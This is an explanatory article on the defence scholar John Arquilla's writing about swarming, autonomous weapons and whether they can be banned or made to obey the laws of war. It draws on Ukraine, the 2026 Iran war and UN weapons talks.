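# John Arquilla on autonomous weapons and arms control for military AI

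## Who is John Arquilla, and what has he written about military AI?

John Arquilla is an American defence scholar and professor emeritus at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, which offers advanced degrees to mid-career officers. He is best known for two ideas from the 1990s, cyberwar and swarming, which he developed with David Ronfeldt at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Since at least 2011 he has also written about weapons that find and attack targets on their own. He wants the US military to automate faster. He doubts that anyone can stop the spread of these weapons, popularly called "killer robots", and would rather states accept rules on how they fight than limits on which weapons they own.

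Most of Arquilla's writing on arms control concerns cyber weapons, such as computer viruses and attacks through networks, and only a small part concerns robots. The two subjects are easy to confuse because he often discusses both within a few pages.

### Career

Arquilla earned his doctorate at Stanford and worked as an analyst at RAND. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, he advised senior leaders during Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and again during the Kosovo War of 1999. His later writing treats Desert Storm as a model and Kosovo as a disappointment. In *Bitskrieg* (2021), he recounts that the American command in Desert Storm knew so much more than Saddam Hussein did that General Norman Schwarzkopf could risk a wide flanking attack. In Kosovo, 78 days of bombing did little damage to Serbian forces.

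In the mid-1990s he was also on the American side at the first major cyber talks with Russia. He told OODA Loop, a security analysis site, that a four-star officer led the Russian delegation, which included several leading information scientists. The Americans sent "just a handful of woolly professors, like me".

Arquilla helped found the defense analysis programme at the Naval Postgraduate School and headed the department from 2011 to 2019, according to the school's profile, *John Arquilla*. The school credits him with coining the word "cyberwar". He also supervised student work on automation, including Hong (2020), *Automation and Artificial Intelligence for Naval ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant comparing the American and Chinese navies. He had recently retired when Military Times interviewed him in September 2021.

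### From cyberwar to intelligent weapons

Arquilla and Ronfeldt, both RAND researchers, published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" in 1993. By cyberwar they meant gaining an information edge over the enemy's forces, so that a small force that knows where everyone is can beat a larger one that does not. To most people the word now means hackers shutting down a power station. In the foreword to *Bitskrieg*, former US defence secretary Leon Panetta quotes Arquilla as saying that armies would have to move from large formations to "smaller, nimbler, highly networked units" and from head-on clashes to swarming.

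Arquilla has since broadened his definition of cyberwar to include the popular meaning. In the OODA Loop interview he described two military forms of cyberwar. One is strategic attack, aimed mostly at infrastructure, which a state can carry out without any other armed force. The other accompanies land, sea and air operations, disrupting the enemy's command systems and making the best use of the information in one's own.

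Swarming is the way of fighting that goes with the second form. In their 2000 RAND study *Swarming and the future of conflict*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt defined it as a "deliberately structured, coordinated, strategic way to perform military strikes from all directions". A swarm may look shapeless from outside, but it differs from a crowd because it is coordinated.

His favourite example, which involves no robots, is the American campaign in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001. Eleven small teams of US Army Green Berets joined local allies and used a web page to share information about targets with one another and with the aircraft overhead. The Taliban government fell within weeks. In an extract from the book, printed in Military Times, Arquilla describes a night on which American forces destroyed more than a hundred trucks full of Taliban troops, and attributes this to the combination of fast-moving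 information and firepower.

That idea leads fairly directly to intelligent weapons. If many small units beat a few large ones, a commander will want more units and will want them to act faster, and coordinating them becomes the hard part. Ten units make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Not every pair has to communicate, but somebody or something has to keep the units from getting in each other's way, and computers can do that faster than staff officers.

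A swarm that takes orders from a distant controller also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Arquilla and the computer scientist Peter Denning discuss this problem in *Automation Will Change Sea Power*, a June 2019 essay for *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They write that if the link fails, a defensive swarm of drones will drop out of the sky or fall into disorder. Each drone therefore needs its own computer and control program, which moves some of the decisions from the controller to the drone. The essay mentions an early trial at the Naval Postgraduate School's test site, where Tim Chung, then a professor, demonstrated a swarm of 50 drones in September 2015.

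Arquilla and Denning count boats, drones, human suicide attackers and even computer code as possible members of a swarm, so a swarm need not be robotic. They say Iran's coastal forces already have a swarming doctrine.

Others have since taken up the idea, mostly with drones in mind. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, a scholarly article on military robotics, counts at least eleven states that had announced military swarm research by 2021. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that drone swarms can make attack possible again on battlefields where cheap sensors and long-range weapons make any large force vulnerable. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, criticises American contractors for selling groups of drones as "swarms" although the machines do not really collaborate. Arquilla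 and Ronfeldt's definition would support this criticism, since it depends on coordination and sets no minimum number.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, is an example of a defensive autonomous weapon. Once its crew turns it on, it detects incoming missiles and shoots at them. In a 2015 column for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American society for computing, Arquilla wrote that crews let the gun fire on its own because many missiles move too fast for human reflexes. He added that a weapon that fires only at close range to defend a ship is unlikely to hit civilians.

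The Harpy, an Israeli drone, carries explosives, searches an area for enemy radars by itself, and dives on those it detects. Both it and the Phalanx fit the definition, but they raise different worries. The Phalanx guards a small patch of sea around its own ship, whereas the Harpy's operator may not know beforehand which radar it will hit or what is next to it.

Arquilla uses "robot" more loosely. In the same column he applies it to the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, a computer joined to an autopilot that flew the last stretch of a bombing run and missed by a quarter of a mile on average. He also applies it to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which finds its own way over difficult terrain. But people choose a Tomahawk's target before launch, so in its usual role it falls outside the definition. Drones that a pilot steers and fires remotely, like the Predator, also fall outside it.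 In cyber conflict, "robot" can mean a hijacked computer, as when Norket (2021), in *NPS Cybersecurity Expert Explores 'Weapons of Mass Disruption' in New Book*, quotes Arquilla on "invasive robot networks".

### *Bitskrieg*

The title of Arquilla's 2021 book, *Bitskrieg*, plays on Blitzkrieg, the fast tank and air attacks with which Germany overran much of Europe early in the Second World War. He argues that computers are changing war as deeply as engines did then, and that armed forces have mostly adopted the new tools without changing how they fight. He expects battles between advanced militaries to become extremely fast, with AI-equipped weapons attacking in swarms. A force would quickly lose such a battle if an enemy disrupted its networks. His stated aim is to keep aggressors from being the first to master this way of fighting.

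Much of the book is about defence against hacking, for which he recommends strong encryption and moving data around instead of keeping it in one place behind a firewall. His main military recommendation is reorganisation. He told Military Times that the United States should replace "a few large things", such as aircraft carriers and bomber fleets, with many small ones, and that the contest with China and Russia is "less about an arms race and more about an organizational race". Later in the same interview, he said that an AI arms race was under way.

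His use of the title word varies slightly. In the preface, "Bitskrieg" means the part of cyberwar that concerns battle. Speaking to OODA Loop, he extended it to include a "strategic" kind, giving the example of a cyberattack that cut off electricity in part of Ukraine. The narrower meaning is the relevant one for autonomous weapons.

Two of the five chapters bear on military AI and its control. The third, "The Next Face of Battle", is Arquilla's fullest treatment of fighting machines. It begins with how slowly militaries innovate, then covers the Afghan campaign, swarming and robotics. One part is about "AI Jane", his name for the intelligent machine that will serve beside GI Joe, and another is about whether a machine could act as a strategist. The fourth chapter, "(Arms) Ctrl+Alt+Esc", is his fullest treatment of arms control, but it concerns cyber weapons rather than fighting machines.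 In it he describes an opportunity that he thinks the United States missed, asks whether the country unintentionally started the cyber arms race, and considers whether states could agree on limits to behaviour.

Reviewers liked the book, with reservations. Nicholas Michael Sambaluk of the Air Force Cyber College, writing in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Bitskrieg* in October 2021, found its ideas persuasive and a good introduction to Arquilla's thinking. His main complaint was that Arquilla holds out hope of "short, sharp wars" but says almost nothing about the tank and aircraft enthusiasts of the 1920s, who also promised faster and cheaper wars with fewer casualties. The Second World War mostly turned out otherwise. Sambaluk suspects that the comparison would have been awkward for Arquilla, who presents Bitskrieg as the successor to Blitzkrieg, because it might make Bitskrieg look like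 one of the early forecasts that came before Blitzkrieg. The criticism seems fair, and it applies to AI Jane as much as to computer networks.

Ciprian Clipa, a Romanian special operations officer, reviewed the book four years later in Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025). He called it "timely and provocative", asked for more case studies, and doubted that cyber arms control would persuade anyone while states distrust each other and struggle to check compliance. Clipa was then studying defense analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Arquilla had taught, so his praise is not an outsider's. Neither reviewer makes more than a passing remark about intelligent weapons.

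The older work has also drawn attention outside the military journals. Ronfeldt (2023), in *Article in The Atlantic Revisits Our Cyberwar and Netwar Writings*, notes that the writer Ian Bogost returned to Arquilla and Ronfeldt's ideas in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Bogost's headline concerned "netwar", the pair's name for conflict fought by networks of people, often through information.

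### A dated guide to the texts

Arquilla gives his views on autonomous weapons in a few places, among a good deal of material on cyber strategy.

- 1993: "Cyberwar Is Coming!", with Ronfeldt. The founding text on the information edge.
- 2000: *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, with Ronfeldt. The tactics to go with it.
- 2011: "From Blitzkrieg to Bitskrieg: The Military Encounter with Computers", among the oldest items on his author page at Communications of the ACM. Mainly about computers and cyberwar, with a short passage on autonomous weapons. The proposals on arms control are for cyber weapons.
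- 1 May 2015: "Meet A.I. Joe", the column with the Phalanx and the Tomahawk. It went into print that July as half of Arquilla (2015), *The Dangers of Military Robots, the Risks of Online Voting*; the other half, on voting, is by Duncan Buell. This is his most direct statement on killer robots and on controlling them, and it runs to about two pages. Near the end he extends the argument to cyberspace.
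- June 2019: "Automation Will Change Sea Power", with Denning. About robots and AI at sea. An earlier version, "Sea Power and Automation", won a contest that the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distinguished Faculty Awarded Top Spot in Prestigious Essay Contest* describes. A journal of Taiwan's defence ministry ran a Chinese translation, Arquilla and Denning (2020), *Automation Will Change Sea Power*.
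- 2021: *Bitskrieg*. He signed the preface in December 2020. It covers both subjects, but the arms control is for cyber weapons.
- 24 August 2021: the interview in OODA Loop's *Bitskrieg* (2021). Cyber only.
- September 2021: the Military Times interview. Cyber and organisation, until a closing answer in which he predicts that AI will matter as much to war in this century as aircraft did in the last.
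- 30 November 2022: the Naval Postgraduate School's *Episode 42*, a podcast with Denning on automation and naval combat.

His other columns for Communications of the ACM are mostly about cyber matters: the ethics of online war, the lack of an American cyber strategy, and a possible cyber arms agreement between the United States and China, which he found intriguing but flawed.

Arquilla's main statements on autonomous weapons come from 2015, 2019 and 2021, when he was still writing largely about what such weapons would do in the future. Few of his texts from 2022 onwards address them, and the podcast is the clearest dated exception. An undated biography at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, still lists *Bitskrieg* as his latest book. The gap matters because the weapons have developed since. In January 2026, a notice in the U.S. Army War College's *Recent Publications* described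 lethal autonomous weapons as becoming "a battlefield reality" and called for the Pentagon to decide when troops may use them.

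## Why does Arquilla want more automation in the US military, and what does he fear from it?

Arquilla expects America's enemies to attack in swarms, with more weapons at once than human crews can handle, and he concludes that the defender must automate as well. But he fears that machines quick enough for this work will make mistakes faster than anyone can correct them. He and Peter Denning present both the case for automation and this fear in their June 2019 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute.

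### A swarm against a warship

A large warship has a limited number of guns and interceptor missiles. If an enemy attacks it from several directions with a great many small drones and boats, each able to do only a little damage, the ship may destroy most of them. But it has to stop nearly all of them, and it may run out of time or ammunition first. Denning and Arquilla think a swarm of Israeli Harpy drones could overwhelm normal ship defences.

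Extra sailors would not solve the problem, because the attack unfolds too quickly for people alone to handle. Denning and Arquilla therefore want the Navy to develop a "reverse swarm" of defensive drones that fly out and destroy the incoming ones. Their argument for autonomy in this part of the essay is mostly that the enemy will try to jam the links between the defensive drones and their controller, so they want each drone to have an onboard computer as well as radios that resist jamming.

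They cite Tim Chung's demonstration with 50 drones as evidence that engineers had made a start. It took place on 27 August, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), not in September as the essay says. Two operators managed two groups of 25 aircraft, which followed leaders and exchanged information over wireless links. Chung compared defending against such a group to playing tennis against an entire class of ten-year-olds, all hitting balls at once. The Navy's account mentions no jamming or opponent, so the flight is evidence that two people can manage 50 drones unopposed, but not that the drones could protect a ship. The Naval Postgraduate School's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research* reports that the same laboratory later tried ten drones against ten.

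### From Go to war games

Denning and Arquilla also want machines to help with planning. Their example is AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It reached grandmaster level in nine hours at chess, 12 hours at shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and 13 days at Go.

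Denning and Arquilla think a version of AlphaZero, the Go-playing AI, could learn to win a war game in a few days, because naval commanders place ships to control the sea much as Go players place stones to control territory. They think a later version might help win real campaigns. The AI would have none of the biases that lead people to see what they expect or want to see. Denning and Arquilla urge the Navy to invest in this technology.

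The analogy is weaker than Denning and Arquilla make it sound. A Go player sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules, whereas an admiral does not know where all the enemy's ships are, and the rules of a war game are guesses about how a war would go. A program that played such a game against itself for a week might just become very good at exploiting those guesses. Denning and Arquilla mention critics who say that AlphaZero is good only at games, and reply that a future version may do better.

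The US military now uses AI for staff work in planning, a much more modest role than that of a machine that has taught itself to win campaigns. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools in the 2026 war on Iran pulled together intelligence and helped rank targets and put together strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons for a raid.

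### The network as the capital ship

A capital ship is a navy's most important kind of warship. For the US Navy, that has been the aircraft carrier since the Second World War. Denning and Arquilla propose that the next capital ship should be a network of carriers and a great many smaller boats, drones and programs, some remotely controlled and others autonomous, so that an enemy who sinks one piece still has to fight the rest.

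They take the idea partly from Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who in the 1990s proposed "network-centric warfare", with one grid for sensors and another for weapons. They say automation will merge the two grids and make both faster and more accurate. They want the Navy to place a "big bet" on this instead of spending a little on everything. When the essay won its prize, Arquilla told the Naval Postgraduate School that automation would affect navies over the next 80 years as deeply as the aircraft carrier had over the previous 80.

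However, a navy whose main asset is a network is more exposed than most to the disruption that Arquilla warns of in *Bitskrieg*. Computers aboard each drone reduce this danger without removing it, because drones that cannot communicate may keep flying but will coordinate poorly.

His historical support is also loose. In *Bitskrieg* he likens Britain's air defences in the Second World War, which joined radar, ground observers and fighters, to the swarms that the Iranian or Chinese navy might use. Sambaluk, reviewing the book for The Strategy Bridge, found the comparison strained. He wrote that the British system was a good example of networking but was probably more hierarchical than Arquilla recommends for a modern force.

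### GI Joe and AI Jane

In 2011 Arquilla blamed the military's slow move toward automation mainly on human self-interest, such as pilots' fear that robots would replace them. He acknowledged the worry that robots might kill civilians by accident, but suggested that overcoming institutional inertia might be all that was necessary. That was too dismissive, and he gave better reasons for going slowly in his later writing.

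By 2021 he was describing a force in which people and machines fight together. "GI Joe and 'AI Jane' are going to get together in the coming years", he said in the Military Times interview, which C4ISRNET also carried. According to Sharma's summary of Arquilla's book in *John Arquilla, Bitskrieg* (2022), troops and robots would serve in the same small, dispersed units, and AI would have an important part in making strategy, which goes further than the 2019 proposal about war games.

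People would supply the judgement in such a force, and machines the speed. Denning and Arquilla explained why in a December 2022 column, *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a computer is fast because everything it needs is in its own stored data, and that for the same reason it cannot detect when circumstances have changed. By then they preferred the term "pairing" to "teaming", because they thought it misleading to treat a machine as a colleague.

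They offered two pieces of evidence that pairing humans with machines works. In a 2019 exercise at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, a small unit that used AI to sort its sensor data beat a much larger conventional one. And in "freestyle" chess, where players may use computers, human-machine teams often beat machines playing alone. The exercise is encouraging, but one win doesn't show how much the AI contributed compared with the unit's other equipment and tactics. Chess is now evidence against pairing, because AlphaZero learned without human help and chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

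### What could go wrong

Arquilla's first worry is that a robot will shoot the wrong people. In his 2015 column for Communications of the ACM, he asked how a robot would tell enemy soldiers from civilians, which human soldiers already find hard in irregular wars, and when it should stop shooting at someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. He had sounded more confident around 2010. He told The New York Times, in a quotation that the USC Center on Communication Leadership & Policy reproduces, that his AI would commit "fewer ethical lapses than a human force". He argued then that software does not act out of anger or malice, which is true, but it can still mistake a civilian for a fighter.

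Keeping a person in charge may not prevent such mistakes. Denning and Arquilla's 2022 column discusses the American drone strike that killed an innocent family in Kabul in August 2021. By their account, an algorithm flagged a car as likely to belong to a suicide bomber, and the operator had a doubt but no time to resolve it. If so, the machine in effect made the decision, although a person authorised it. The same worry applies to software that only suggests targets. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the U.S. Army War College, notes that Israel's Lavender system reportedly identified up to 37,000 people in Gaza as possibly linked to Hamas, which sped up air strikes and contributed to heavy civilian casualties.

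In 2015, Arquilla worried even more about hijacking. Iran had captured an American drone in 2011 and claimed to have hacked it and landed it safely. Arquilla did not vouch for the claim, but he asked what would happen if an enemy took over a whole force of robots and turned them on their owners. He thought this would take great technical skill and complete control of the radio spectrum, and that the result would be catastrophic. The 2019 proposal to put a computer in every drone partly addresses this worry, since a drone that needs no radio link is harder to hijack by radio, though it is also harder to call back.

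Denning and Arquilla's technical worries in 2019 were about neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. Programmers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules, and training adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until it gives the right answers. The result can be a table of billions of numbers, which makes it very hard to find out why the network gave a particular answer. Denning and Arquilla compare this to looking for a criminal's motives in a brain scan. Networks can also fail on inputs unlike those in their training. In one study they cite, a program mistook a stop sign spattered with bird droppings for a speed limit sign.

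If such programs controlled the weapons on two opposing fleets, a war could start by accident. For example, automated American and Chinese ships might be following each other around the South China Sea when the software on one side misreads a turn as the start of an attack and fires. The software on the other side could fire back within seconds. Denning and Arquilla warn that a clash in these waters could escalate before human operators had time to intervene. They noted in 2022 that automatic missile defences have mistaken airliners for enemy warplanes.

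Denning and Arquilla want automation because they think people are too slow to stop a swarm. If so, people are also too slow to stop a mistaken response to one, which makes automation dangerous. Denning and Arquilla rely on human-machine teams for judgement, but a person with two seconds to decide cannot exercise much. People could exercise more beforehand, for example by allowing a defensive swarm to fire at drones but never at ships with crews. Denning and Arquilla do not discuss limits of this kind in the essay, although such limits would probably reduce the military usefulness of a defensive swarm less than that of other autonomous weapons.

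Some of the technical pessimism is out of date. In June 2019 Denning and Arquilla wrote that human-quality insight in machines "remains far off". By late 2026, AI systems have solved research problems in mathematics that had defeated people for decades, so "far off" is no longer a fair description. The 2022 column, published within weeks of ChatGPT's release, became outdated even faster. It predicted that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts. One reason it gave was that a network cannot adapt to a new situation without retraining, but current models can often act on a description of new circumstances straight away. The worry about context still applies, though more narrowly. A drone operator often cannot check whether the figure in a doorway is a soldier before the drone has to fire, whereas mathematicians have time to check a machine's proof.

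### The race with China

In 2015 Arquilla claimed that an AI arms race had begun and listed national programmes as evidence, though the examples were uneven in quality. For Britain he named Taranis, a combat aircraft with autonomous capabilities, and Porton Man, which he took as a sign that the British were "moving toward fielding robot soldiers". Taranis was an experimental aircraft that never entered service. Porton Man is a mannequin that the UK Ministry of Defence uses to test suits designed to protect against chemical and biological weapons. More than a hundred sensors record what happens to the body inside the suit. The mannequin can march, run, kneel and raise its arms as if to aim a rifle, and the ministry jokingly announced it as its "newest recruit", which may explain Arquilla's mistake.

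He was more careful about Russia, writing that its Strelok sharpshooter and Metalliste machine-gun systems apparently had some autonomy but seemed to be under fairly close human control. He did not expect that control to last.

China impressed Arquilla most. He credited it with sea mines that sense what type of ship is approaching and move stealthily to attack it, and with others that can detect and attack helicopters overhead. The US Navy was developing autonomous mine-clearing machines in response, so the undersea contest was becoming one between robots. Arquilla gave no source for the Chinese mines. The general idea was not new, since the US Navy had a Cold War mine called Captor that recognised a submarine by its sound and released a torpedo at it. The mines are better evidence that weapons have long chosen their own targets than that China had pulled ahead in AI.

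The 2019 essay treats the Chinese navy as a rival building its own network of smart weapons in the East and South China Seas, and recommends sending swarms to confront it. By 2021 Arquilla thought the United States was "a little bit behind the Russians and a lot behind the Chinese", mainly in organisation. The French and British had tanks and aircraft before 1940 but scattered them among their existing forces, and he thought the Americans were now doing the same with information technology.

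Stated US policy has since moved in his direction. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes a US military AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that aims to break down bureaucratic barriers and includes Swarm Forge among its most prominent projects. China's progress with swarms is harder to judge because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Outsiders have not seen its swarms work under jamming and fire, so "a lot behind" remains an estimate.

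### Ukraine and Iran

The best evidence on his predictions comes from Ukraine, where drones cause 70–80% of battlefield casualties, according to Kirichenko. Both sides heavily jam each other's radio links. One response has been to control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which requires no autonomy. Another is to put a computer on the drone itself, as Denning and Arquilla recommended for defensive swarms. Volunteers can add AI targeting to a Ukrainian drone for as little as $25, and the software guides it over the last stretch to the target.

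Kirichenko reports that AI raised the hit rate of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, from 30–50% to around 80%. A crew that needed two or three drones for each hit would now need little more than one. He does not break the figure down by unit or target type, so it is best to treat it as rough. Results also depend heavily on how well the software is trained. Cheap build-your-own kits flooded the front in 2024 but soon failed because their software had been poorly trained.

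Arquilla was right about jamming and right that onboard computers would help, but these drones are mostly not autonomous weapons. The pilots whom Kirichenko quotes want a person to identify the target before the software takes over, and one of them says that nobody should trust algorithms with human lives. This is close to the pairing Denning and Arquilla favour. Coordinated swarms that carry out missions by themselves were still a forecast in October 2025, when a Ukrainian drone commander told Kirichenko he expected them.

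Ukraine has also given Arquilla a good example of many small weapons beating a few large ones. In June 2025 it smuggled drones close to airfields around Russia and launched them at parked bombers. AI helped aim them at the weakest points. Kirichenko puts the damage at 34% of Russia's long-range bomber fleet.

Lindsay (2023), a sceptic about military AI, joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away. Software can now steer a drone for its final seconds, which partly rebuts him. His argument is stronger when he observes that armies have had more trouble with coordination, and have become stuck in longer wars, as they have come to depend more on information systems. The war in Ukraine is now in its fifth year, which is hard to reconcile with the "short, sharp wars" that Arquilla hoped for.

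The American war on Iran tested a different part of Arquilla's argument. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) counts more than 13,000 American strikes in 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. In June its government was still in place and had kept its stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. Large numbers of cheap weapons had held out against a few expensive ones, much as Arquilla would have predicted, but without the automation he wants. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the retired US general Jack Shanahan said that Iran's drones had no AI as far as anyone could tell.

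The American side relied on AI so heavily that some commentators called the war the "first AI war", the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a 2026 essay for Noema magazine, Arquilla writes that strategic air power, "even AI-aided", had failed again. He begins with the bombing of an Iranian elementary school on the first day of the war, which killed 150 people, 120 of them children.

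In his latest book, *The Troubled American Way of War* (2026), Arquilla says the United States has fixated on strategic air power, nuclear weapons and "computational analytics" at the expense of real innovation. His emphasis has changed since 2019, when he wanted the Navy to buy a machine that could learn to win war games. The change is smaller than it looks, because he had already complained in 2021 that the Americans were attaching new technology to old ways of fighting, and an air campaign that uses AI to find targets faster is a clear example.

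## Does Arquilla think autonomous weapons can be banned?

Arquilla thinks autonomous weapons probably can't be banned. He wrote in May 2015, at the end of his Communications of the ACM column "Meet A.I. Joe", that "there may be no way, ultimately, to stop the spread of killer robots". He added that, at the very least, robots should have to observe the laws of armed conflict as human soldiers do. Those laws protect civilians and soldiers who surrender, among others.

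The column discusses an April 2013 UN report that called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots". Its author was Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN. Heyns wanted states to pause testing, making and using these weapons until governments had agreed on rules, rather than ban them permanently. Arquilla called the report part of a "valiant effort" to prevent an AI arms race, but thought the race had already begun. He concluded that it was "high time" for an international conference on arms control for robots. Governments had already made a start. Experts from the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had met in Geneva in May 2014 and again about two weeks before his column appeared.

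Arquilla gives evidence for only one part of the case against a ban, that the race is already on. He lists British, Russian and Chinese weapons and adds that robots are taking over attack and defence in cyberspace, an area where he says little can be discussed openly. He does not explain why a treaty could not slow a race that has started. He also does not mention inspection or enforcement, so his remark about the spread of killer robots is an assertion, which he softens with "may". He argues briefly for holding talks, saying that the race makes them urgent and that they would keep alive the ideal of peaceful robots that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in 1942.

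He also doesn't say what a conference could achieve if nobody can stop the spread. He probably means that it could set rules for how states use robots, even if it could not keep states from having them.

Arquilla's later work is more about building autonomous weapons than banning them. In their 2019 essay, he and Denning urge the Navy to develop autonomous defensive drones, which a country observing Heyns's moratorium could not deploy. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since Arquilla had praised the moratorium without asking the United States to adopt it. The arms control chapter in *Bitskrieg* is about cyber weapons, so it is poor evidence of whether he had changed his mind about autonomous weapons.

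### Is it too late?

States have banned a weapon that was already in development. In 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage people's eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising another, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. That October the parties to the CCW agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled its weapon the same month, and blinding lasers never became standard equipment anywhere. Human Rights Watch had campaigned against blinding lasers, and in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) it offered the laser ban as a model for a ban on killer robots. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the ban did not cover those uses.

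Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has campaigned for a treaty since 2015, worries more about mass production of autonomous weapons than about the first ones built. Small drones that hunt people need no pilots, so a few people could launch thousands of them. If that is the main danger, a treaty could still be useful after prototypes exist, because making such weapons by the million takes factories and suppliers, which governments can regulate.

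Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is closer to Arquilla. In *Army of None* (2018), he argues that a ban is more likely to work if the weapon seems horrible, it has little military value, and only a few countries need to cooperate. Blinding lasers seemed horrible and had little military value, since an army without them can still shoot enemy soldiers. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, and no navy will scrap the automatic guns that protect its ships from missiles.

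Scharre seems right that the laser ban is a weak precedent for banning all autonomous weapons. It is a better precedent for banning those that hunt individual people, which seem more horrible and which most armies can still do without. In a 2019 paper, Russell, Scharre and five other researchers proposed a temporary moratorium on these weapons, with possible exceptions.

It may not be too late for a ban. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). But Ukrainian volunteers already add AI targeting to drones cheaply, so there may not be much time left for a treaty that relies on controlling factories. Arquilla's evidence showed that several countries wanted autonomous weapons in 2015, just as several had wanted blinding lasers twenty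 years earlier.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's permission to fire. A software update could also remove that requirement within a day. Scharre considers this a serious obstacle to any ban. Each side would suspect the other of keeping the forbidden software ready, and would be tempted to do the same.

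The definition that the CCW's expert group agreed on in September 2026 does not remove the difficulty. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that a weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack have picked out the particular formation it attacks, but falls inside if they give it only a class of targets and it picks from that class by itself.

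By that test, the radar-hunting Harpy would count as a lethal autonomous weapon, but a Ukrainian drone that follows a tank its pilot has chosen would not. The distinction is sensible, but the two drones could carry much the same computer and camera.

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, accepts that counting weapons will not work here and argues that a treaty should instead regulate which decisions are left to people. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check compliance with such a rule. Each weapon would keep a tamper-proof record of who authorised each attack, and investigators could ask for it after a suspicious incident. These records could expose a violation afterwards but not prevent one, and a country at war might refuse to hand them over.

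A ban can also work without inspectors. The blinding-laser ban has none, and the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has no routine inspections, yet most of the world joined the landmine treaty and its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. Human Rights Watch argues that such treaties stigmatize a weapon, and that the stigma affects even countries that haven't joined. But the stigma can weaken. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and the United States, Russia and China had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problems sooner, because these weapons are more useful than landmines. This supports Arquilla's doubt that their spread can be stopped altogether. But a treaty that some countries refuse or abandon can still mean fewer of the weapons, and he does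 not consider that possibility.

### Could a robot obey the laws of war?

Even Arquilla's minimum demand would be hard for a machine to meet. The laws of armed conflict require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for applying this last rule, called proportionality. A commander has to judge, for example, how much it matters to destroy a bridge today, which depends on the rest of the campaign, and a drone may have no information about that.

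Around 2010, Arquilla argued that robots might eventually follow the rules better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued the same. By 2015 Arquilla was less sure, but he demanded that robots obey the law and did not explain how they could.

Whether a robot can do so depends heavily on where people use it. Firing a Phalanx gun at missiles over open sea will rarely raise hard legal questions, but using a drone to look for armed men in a town will raise them constantly, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a fighter may have just dropped his. AI has become much better at recognising objects since 2015, but recognising that a man has no rifle does not show whether he has given up or gone to fetch another.

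The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would deal with this by limiting the targets. In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. The weapon would then not have to make most of the judgements it is likely to get wrong. Civilians may still be beside a tank, so somebody would also have to limit where and when the weapon could search.

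When a robot breaks the law, it may be hard to find anyone to punish. Human Rights Watch described this problem in *Mind the Gap*, published a few weeks before Arquilla's column. A court can convict a commander who ordered a war crime, or who should have known that subordinates would commit one and did nothing. A commander who launches a well-tested drone that unexpectedly fires on surrendering troops may not meet either condition. The programmer wrote the code years earlier and intended no crime.

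The accountability gap is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. A state remains responsible for what its forces do with any weapon, and a commander who knowingly sends an unreliable drone into a crowded town could face trial. But in some cases people will die unlawfully without anyone having committed a crime.

Arquilla's wording does not help, because he places the obligation on the robots, while the law binds states and people. In its March 2026 draft, the expert group rightly stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its statement *Box V* (2026). A workable version of his demand would bar people from using a robot where they cannot expect it to stay within the law.

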